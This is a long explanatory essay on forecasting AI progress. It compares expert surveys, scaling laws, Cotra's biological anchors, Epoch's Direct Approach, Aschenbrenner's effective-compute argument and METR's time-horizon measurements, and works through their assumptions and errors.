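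One of the longer-range task forecasts has already proved far too late. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 respondents. Their median date for AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, 28 years before that date, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In the 2023 survey, researchers had expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do mathematics of that kind.

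This miss shows that researchers can be roughly right about the average task over five years and decades wrong about a task in a field close to their own. It doesn't mean that the HLMI date is also 28 years too late, because that date depends on the last task machines learn to do. That could be a physical task such as surgery or house wiring, and progress in robotics had been slower than forecast when Levermore checked.

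### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts surveys usually reach a new sample each time, and most respondents spend little time on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament with the superforecasters, set up a panel to follow the same people as their forecasts come due. The panel launched in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three surveys, which covered AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The Institute also questions superforecasters and members of the public so it can compare the groups.

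LEAP's best-known early result turned out to be misstated. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario and a 28% chance of the "slow" one, out of three scenarios the Institute had described for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant without transformative effects.

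Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the Institute had asked the experts a different question. It had asked them what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched events.

An expected share of future votes is different from a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate". Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's verdict. After the criticism, the Institute changed its report to describe 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

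The panel's questions about measurable outcomes do not have this problem, and the early results show that experts expected slower progress than has occurred. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

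By October 2026, forecasters had underestimated AI progress on other measures too. Todd, a member of the panel, reports that most forecasters expected AI to finish three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. Most also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most had expected no large effect on output or employment by this point, and none has appeared.

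Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Todd attributes much of the error to uncertainty about which trend to extend. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one.

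## Language benchmarks, training compute and transformative AI

Todd and the other panelists had to decide which trend to extend. Forecasters who worked on language models had a much smoother trend than any test score provided. It relates a model's cross-entropy loss to its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

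### How loss falls with compute

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models in 2020, and found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a revised law in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. Developers can reduce only the other two terms, which together make up the reducible loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

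Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.25 and a total loss of 1.94. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger would take 100 times as much compute and cut the reducible loss to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve it again.

The balance between model size and amount of training text also matters. Google's PaLM, also from 2022, had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 780 billion tokens. It used over four times as much compute as Chinchilla, yet the formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.23, only slightly lower than Chinchilla's.

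A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and 100 times more compute would raise that to 16%. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the larger model would pass a law exam. A forecaster also needs a second curve that relates loss to test scores, and a reason to think that a particular score matters.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

Lukas Finnveden drew that second curve in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3 on about 50 benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, trivia, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words.

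The raw scores were not comparable, since guessing earns 50% on a yes-or-no test and almost nothing on a translation test. Finnveden put them on one scale:

normalized score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a test with four options and a realistic maximum of 95%, a model with 60% accuracy gets a normalized score of (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. Some of the maximums were guesses. Where OpenAI reported a human score, Finnveden set the maximum about five points above it.

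Finnveden then averaged the categories with equal weight. A simple average of all the benchmarks seemed to speed up sharply at the end, mainly because ten of them were arithmetic tests on which the largest models had suddenly improved.

All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones could use efficiently. Plotting scores against model size would therefore have understated the benefit of size, so Finnveden plotted them against the logarithm of the loss. This assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data while the other is large and trained on little.

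Scores in most categories rose at similar rates and in fairly straight lines. Finnveden extended these trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves, because the data were too noisy to show where scores would start to level off. The straight lines were probably too optimistic above 90%, and the S-curves were perhaps slightly too pessimistic.

To convert loss into compute, Finnveden used the formulas from Kaplan and colleagues. Two of these contradict each other for models beyond about a trillion parameters, and Finnveden relied on the one that required more compute there. A dollar bought about 2.4 × 10^17 operations in 2020, which gave the following costs for near-perfect scores:

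| Assumption | Cost of training |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, roughly the minimum | $1 billion |
| 100,000 to 1 million times, more likely than not enough | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| The same, allowing for better algorithms and scarcer data | $10–100 billion |
| The same, after 5–10 years of cheaper hardware | $1–10 billion |

Finnveden expected a model with such scores to be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably not to most of the economy. Finnveden linked the curves to transformative AI through a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how large a transformative model would need to be. The curves approached the maximum near Cotra's median size, which Finnveden took as some evidence that the median was about right. The evidence is weak because Cotra's 80% range ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters, so the curves could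 have leveled off almost anywhere without contradicting it.

### Checks against PaLM and GPT-4

Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* added PaLM's scores to the curves fitted to GPT-3 in April 2022. A year later, Finnveden updated the graphs with Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Model | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | Sentence completion, pronoun puzzles, trivia |
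| GPT-4 | Grade-school science questions | Everyday events | Pronoun puzzles, reading with arithmetic |

The average was on the curve both times. PaLM 2 was also close to the trend, although the figures for its size and training data came from a press leak. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. It had not disclosed the training compute, so Finnveden used an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations.

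The newer models landed on the curve, which was slightly disappointing because algorithms had improved since GPT-3 and should have pushed these models above it. Finnveden also put little weight on PaLM's average, since the choice of equal weights was arbitrary.

Three categories had never followed the pattern. On arithmetic and unscrambling, small models made no progress, but larger ones improved very fast. Finnveden attributed this to the tasks being narrow and having a trick to them, so that a model that starts to get the trick soon gets most questions right. The third category was Adversarial Natural Language Inference, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is consistent with a description. Its makers had paid people to write questions that fooled a language model, retrained the model on those questions, and repeated the process. Only the largest GPT-3 did noticeably better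 than chance, but PaLM made large gains.

By 2023, Finnveden thought that reaching an average of 90% would take about ten times more compute, and 95% about a thousand times more. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run that year cost $61 million. At the same price per unit of compute, reaching those scores would have cost about $600 million and $61 billion. The 2020 estimate of $1–10 billion falls between these two figures.

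As of late 2026, Finnveden's forecast of test scores looks good. Finnveden was also right to be cautious about the economy, since AI has long surpassed these benchmarks without, as Todd found, having a large effect on output or employment. But the forecast gave no independent date for transformative AI.

### Owen's back-test and the dispute over sudden jumps

Finnveden tested one set of curves on three new models. David Owen ran a larger test for Epoch AI in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), with 36 model sizes from 11 families, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss. He then left out the models with the most compute, fitted an S-curve from loss to score on the rest, and used it to predict the scores of the models he had left out.

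Predictions of overall scores on two collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU, were off by an average of 6 percentage points when extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute. Errors grew with larger extrapolations, and predictions were poor when every model in the fitted data still scored near the bottom of the scale.

Performance on individual tasks was harder to predict. Prediction errors were under 10% for more than half of the tasks, but much larger for a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks. Even so, the curves beat both chance and a simple average for each task.

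Owen also forecast that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10^25 operations, with about a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10^26. If compute for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes about 20 months to get from the first figure to the second. By early 2025, the best models had saturated BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the benchmark's more difficult tasks, and Google researchers had built a harder replacement. That fits the forecast, although those models had also been trained in step-by-step reasoning, which the curves did not cover.

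The badly predicted tasks were at the center of a wider argument. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger models have, and which nobody could have predicted by extending the small models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rules create most of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If only a fully correct answer counts, its score is p^10:

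| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on individual digits can rise steadily while accuracy on the whole sum stays near zero and then shoots up. A forecaster who tracks the digits may see the jump coming, but the jump still matters to an employer or anyone else who needs the whole sum to be right. Forecasting it requires knowing in advance which smaller steps a task depends on, which is much easier for addition than for running a research project.

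Critics also disputed the shape of the curve. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed "broken" scaling laws in 2022, which join several power-law segments with smooth bends, and a commenter on Finnveden's 2023 update argued that S-curves extrapolate badly by comparison. Finnveden replied that the benchmark data were too noisy for fitting a line to the last few points. Finnveden thought the disagreement was about whether a model's early improvement over chance helps predict how fast it will later approach the maximum. The two speeds are linked in an S-curve but can be unrelated in a broken law. More flexible curves fit past data better, but they cannot show where a bend will come if no model has reached it.

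### What Cotra took from the brain

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually known as the biological anchors report, hardly used test scores. It asked when a developer would be able to afford enough compute to train a transformative model. To estimate how much compute was enough, Cotra compared AI training with several processes that produced, or might reproduce, human intelligence. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the weight and the median for each:

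| Anchor | Weight | Median operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10% | 10^41 |

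Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these figures were much too low.

The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second of reading is enough. For a skill such as long-term planning, the result of a change might not be clear for months, so each piece of training data takes far more compute. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 30 years and called the horizon's length the largest source of uncertainty.

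The three brain-sized anchors, which together had 65% of the weight, combined biology with machine learning. Cotra estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and multiplied the result by ten because artificial networks are probably less efficient. She then used the ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks to estimate the model's size, and scaling laws to estimate how much training data it would need.

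Cotra's model used a benchmark directly only to forecast algorithmic progress. Researchers at OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score on ImageNet halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower and assumed a halving every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that hardware prices would halve every two and a half years and that spending would rise to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. The model gave an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, then moved it to about 2040 in 2022, partly because automating AI research now seemed enough to set off the larger transformation.

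### Why biological anchors gave late dates

Cotra estimated progress in both hardware and algorithms. This leads to the idea of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, each of its operations counts as three.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but algorithmic efficiency had grown about threefold a year rather than the roughly 30% she expected. Over five years, efficiency would grow less than 4-fold at the expected rate and more than 240-fold at the measured one. Effective compute, which combines algorithmic efficiency with physical compute, had been growing 10.7-fold a year.

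Most of this error came from the ImageNet result. Unadjusted, it implies improvement of 68% a year, far below threefold, and Cotra then adjusted it in the wrong direction. Alexander attributes the difference to the task, since matching AlexNet was easy by then and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates for language models, all of which are three- to fourfold a year.

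In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include the effect of AI on AI research and got a median forecast of 2043. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates. The choice of anchors turned out to matter much less, since dropping all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

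Critics had anticipated some of this. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two parameters she had spent little time on. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values for uncertain rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant, which had not happened by early 2026.

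Compute estimates based on a comparison with the brain can also rise when training methods improve. When Chinchilla showed that models should train on more text, Finnveden put the new scaling law into Cotra's brain-sized anchors, and the median compute requirement rose about 300-fold. In a forecast based on benchmarks, the same discovery lowered the compute needed to reach any given score. A better method cannot make an ability harder to reach, because developers could keep using the old one. Cotra's requirement rose only because her model fixed the network's size in advance and assumed that developers would train it on the ideal amount of text.

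### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model, which gave a median date of 2029, replaced the human brain as the reference point with a test in which a judge tries to tell a language model's writing from an expert's. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* how this test converts a language model's loss into something people can interpret.

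An ideal judge knows exactly how likely the human and the model each are to write any given token. Every token shifts the odds a little toward one of them. On average, when the text is human, the shift equals the model's reducible loss, so a model with half the reducible loss can write about twice as much before the judge is sure. Real judges are slower than ideal ones by some factor s. For 90% confidence, the formula works out to roughly

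tokens needed = 1.76 × s / reducible loss

Epoch AI's median guess for s was 53. With that value and Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25, the judge needs about 380 tokens, or a few paragraphs. For the judge to need a whole scientific paper, which averages about 5,600 tokens, the reducible loss has to fall to about 0.017. According to the scaling law, that takes about 2 × 10^31 operations, a million times the estimate for GPT-4.

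That number depends heavily on s. Epoch AI's staff thought there was a 70% chance that s was between about 10 and 290. At 290, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 16 times the estimate for GPT-4. At 10, it gives about 10^36, more than a billion times as many. Nobody had measured s, but Barnett and Besiroglu proposed doing so with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

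They call the result an upper bound because a model that nobody can tell from an expert must be at least as competent as one, but a model could be that competent without resembling an expert. For example, a program can play Go brilliantly in a style no human would use. Developers may also find ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating researchers' writing. Epoch AI later adjusted for this by moving its estimates closer to 10^25 operations, which reduced a requirement of 10^32 to 10^30.

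The bound assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the models used to fit it, and that it applies to scientific writing even though Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to general internet text. It also assumes that a model able to write a convincing scientific paper could have done the experiments. If writing the paper is easier than doing the research, the compute required could exceed the "upper bound".

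The forecast gave a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 but only 85% by 2050, because spending on training was growing so fast that it would soon reach a ceiling set by world output. If spending at that level wasn't enough, progress would slow down. In late 2026 the median date is still three years away, so it is too early to judge the forecast by whether transformative AI has arrived. Much of the progress since 2024 came from training models to reason through problems and giving them more time to do it, which need not lower their loss on ordinary text. This is the kind of shortcut that would make the training compute actually required lower than the forecast's upper bound.

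### Aschenbrenner's case for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument from effective compute in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that AGI, by which he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

Aschenbrenner started from the progress between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude over that period, and expected it to grow by another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. He therefore expected another jump in ability of about the same size, from the level of a smart high-schooler to that of an expert.

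The growth in compute was the best-supported part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He assumed that physical compute and algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. Alexander's retrospective gives measured rates of 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms. Together they give 4.1 orders of magnitude in four years, a little below Aschenbrenner's best guess. At that pace, effective compute would again have grown as much as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4 between mid-2027 and the start of 2029.

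One objection is that this growth cannot last, because money, electricity and training text will run short. Aschenbrenner largely agreed about money and electricity, arguing that growth in the 2020s was a one-time surge and that progress would slow afterward if AGI had not arrived. He thought companies would probably find ways around the shortage of text, but widened the range of his forecast because they might not.

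It is also doubtful that orders of magnitude from different sources can be added together. An algorithm that triples efficiency on one task may do little for another, as the ImageNet error showed, and some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Two models with the same effective compute could therefore have quite different abilities.

The school comparison has much less support. GPT-4 did well on exams written for high-school and university students, but it could not hold a summer job and learn from mistakes made in the first week, as a smart high-schooler can. The gap between a preschooler and a high-schooler also may not equal the gap between a high-schooler and a researcher, and the same multiple of compute may not be enough to close both. Benchmarks could not settle this, since most of those available in 2024 tested only exam questions.

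Besides more compute, Aschenbrenner expected large gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that kept a capable model from being useful. Chatbots had to answer at once, had little memory of the user's work, and could not use a computer as an employee does. He predicted that fixing this would turn them into something like remote coworkers. Unhobbling made his forecast more plausible, but it did not make the date more precise because he could not give a growth rate for it. His emphasis on unhobbling was one of his better judgments, since models that take time to reason appeared within months.

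By late 2026, his forecast has held up better than most experts would have predicted. Effective compute has grown roughly as he expected, and AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September, so the jump from high-schooler to expert came early in mathematics. His deadline is still a year away, and he predicted that AI would do the whole job of an AI researcher. That job includes choosing what to work on and carrying projects through for months, which effective compute doesn't measure.

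## Measuring AI by the length of task it can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, tries to measure directly how well they carry a project through. Its researchers give AI systems tasks that take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours, and estimate how long a task each system can finish. They call the result a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025, and their chart of it soon became one of the most widely shared in AI. (Cotra's biological anchors report used "horizon" in a different sense.)

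### From timed tasks to a horizon

The original study had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These five show the range:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
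| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster |

METR first timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that is less affected by one very slow attempt. Where they had no usable times, they used a researcher's or expert's estimate.

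METR then runs each AI system on every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Systems tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve that falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. The curve depends on the logarithm of the task's length, so going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly 50%. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the other horizon that METR reports:

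80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The 80% horizons were typically about five times shorter, which corresponds to a β of 0.86. A model with those two values would have these chances:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88% |
| 10 minutes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 50% |
| 250 minutes | 20% |
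| 500 minutes | 12% |

The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about 14 seconds, but that figure means very little. Thomas Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring 99% reliability would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors. This limitation is serious because, as Kwa also noted, some work is not worth automating unless AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

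A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI system can work alone for that long. AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The system's success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50% on average, but it varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

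### Why hours instead of percentages

Kwa and colleagues wanted a scale that would outlast any one benchmark. Ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with the reasoning models of 2025. The time a task takes a human has no upper limit, so researchers can add longer tasks as AI improves without starting a new scale. An employer can also picture a day's work more easily than a benchmark score of 86%.

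Task length depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make repairs to METR's own software than the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for other tasks, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for an experienced insider. METR recommends thinking of its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

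### Doubling times from 2025 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and saw signs that the doubling had sped up in 2024. At seven months per doubling, Claude's 50-minute horizon in early 2025 would reach about six hours by November 2026.

METR revised the test in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year:

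| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new version lowered the estimated horizons of two early GPT-4 models by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The models were the same, so most of this change came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. For the oldest models, METR reused its original estimates.

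By spring 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

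On November 20 METR published results on new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The 27-hour figure is more than four times what the seven-month trend implied and close to Cotra's original forecast, though she had different tasks in mind.

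The faster pace may not apply to other kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, so AI companies can train models on them directly.

In July 2025, METR applied its method to other fields and found doubling times ranging from 2.5 to 17 months. The horizons varied even more. Kwa reports that they were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models were bad at interpreting images. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

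For some tasks, the time a person needs is not a good guide to how difficult the task is for AI. On questions about videos, METR found little correlation between how long people took and how often AI succeeded. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and AI's success rate. The price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa does not know why the correlation is missing.

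### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues used one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone. Going from a 27-hour horizon to 167 hours takes log(167/27) / log 2, or about 2.6, doublings. That is about 9 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 18 months if it doubles every 7 months.

An employer might reasonably want a success rate higher than 50%. If 80% horizons are still five times shorter than 50% horizons, the starting point is 5.4 hours instead of 27, and reaching a month takes 2.3 more doublings.

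| AI finishes month-long tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 80% of the time | May 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach the 50% milestone between late 2028 and early 2031. Both dates in the table's first row are earlier, even the one that assumes the original doubling time, because the horizon grew so much in the meantime.

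The calculation assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted past data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to the version 1.1 data, and they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa sees a good argument for growth faster than exponential. An AI system that could do everything a person can could finish tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. Forecasts of automated coding depend heavily on how soon growth steepens.

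It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. Most month-long projects involve other people, while METR's tasks up to early 2026 were self-contained and included no conversations with a colleague or manager. A system with a month-long horizon might need the same supervision as an employee or none at all, and Kwa says there is no right answer because METR had no tasks to distinguish the two. Measuring such a horizon would also be expensive, because timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled labor, more than six times what the original study used.

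### Errors in the horizon and errors in the trend

Even the shorter tasks have uncertain lengths. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts took within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four.

To test how much this matters, the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in human completion times and for failed human attempts. A consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

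The doubling time is steadier because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task really took half as long as METR thought, every horizon would be half as long, and the time between doublings would stay the same. The date for month-long tasks would move only slightly. If 27 hours is off by up to a factor of 2.3, the true value is between 12 and 62 hours, and the date shifts by up to about four months at the recent rate. Using the old doubling time instead of the new one shifts it by nine months.

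Errors that grow with task length are more worrying because they change the doubling time. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the lengths of the rest. If those estimates were too long, METR would have overstated the recent acceleration. Barry thinks METR probably overestimated many of the longest tasks, since the largest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. His rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. But if METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

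The choice of tasks probably matters more than the human times assigned to them. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while METR's change of tasks in January had shortened it by about 20%. Barry also considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons. When he left out the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the horizon.

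The logistic curve also causes some odd results. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its results, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The real model occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and to fit those failures the curve had to slope more gently, which pushed the 50% point out to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The gap between the two horizons may therefore be smaller than in METR's figures, which would bring the 80% dates in the table closer to the 50% dates.

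### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's chart shows a doubling from 5 to 10 minutes as the same size as a doubling from 5 to 10 hours. This is reasonable only if difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a curve whose slope can change to fit the data.

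The spline was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried.

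This mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the spline and METR's method gave nearly the same estimates. Growth from 50 minutes to 27 hours happened entirely above the flat region, so the recent trend doesn't depend on that region. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

They also estimated each model's overall ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart seems to track ability well even in the range where its minutes are misleading. *BRIDGE* (2026) also supports the general link between time and difficulty. It found that a linear fit to the logarithm of the time humans take accounted for 81% of the variation in how difficult METR's tasks were for AI.

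Nobody knows whether that line continues to 167 hours. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, a small improvement in AI could extend the horizon from a week to several months. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could stall even as AI keeps improving at the same rate.

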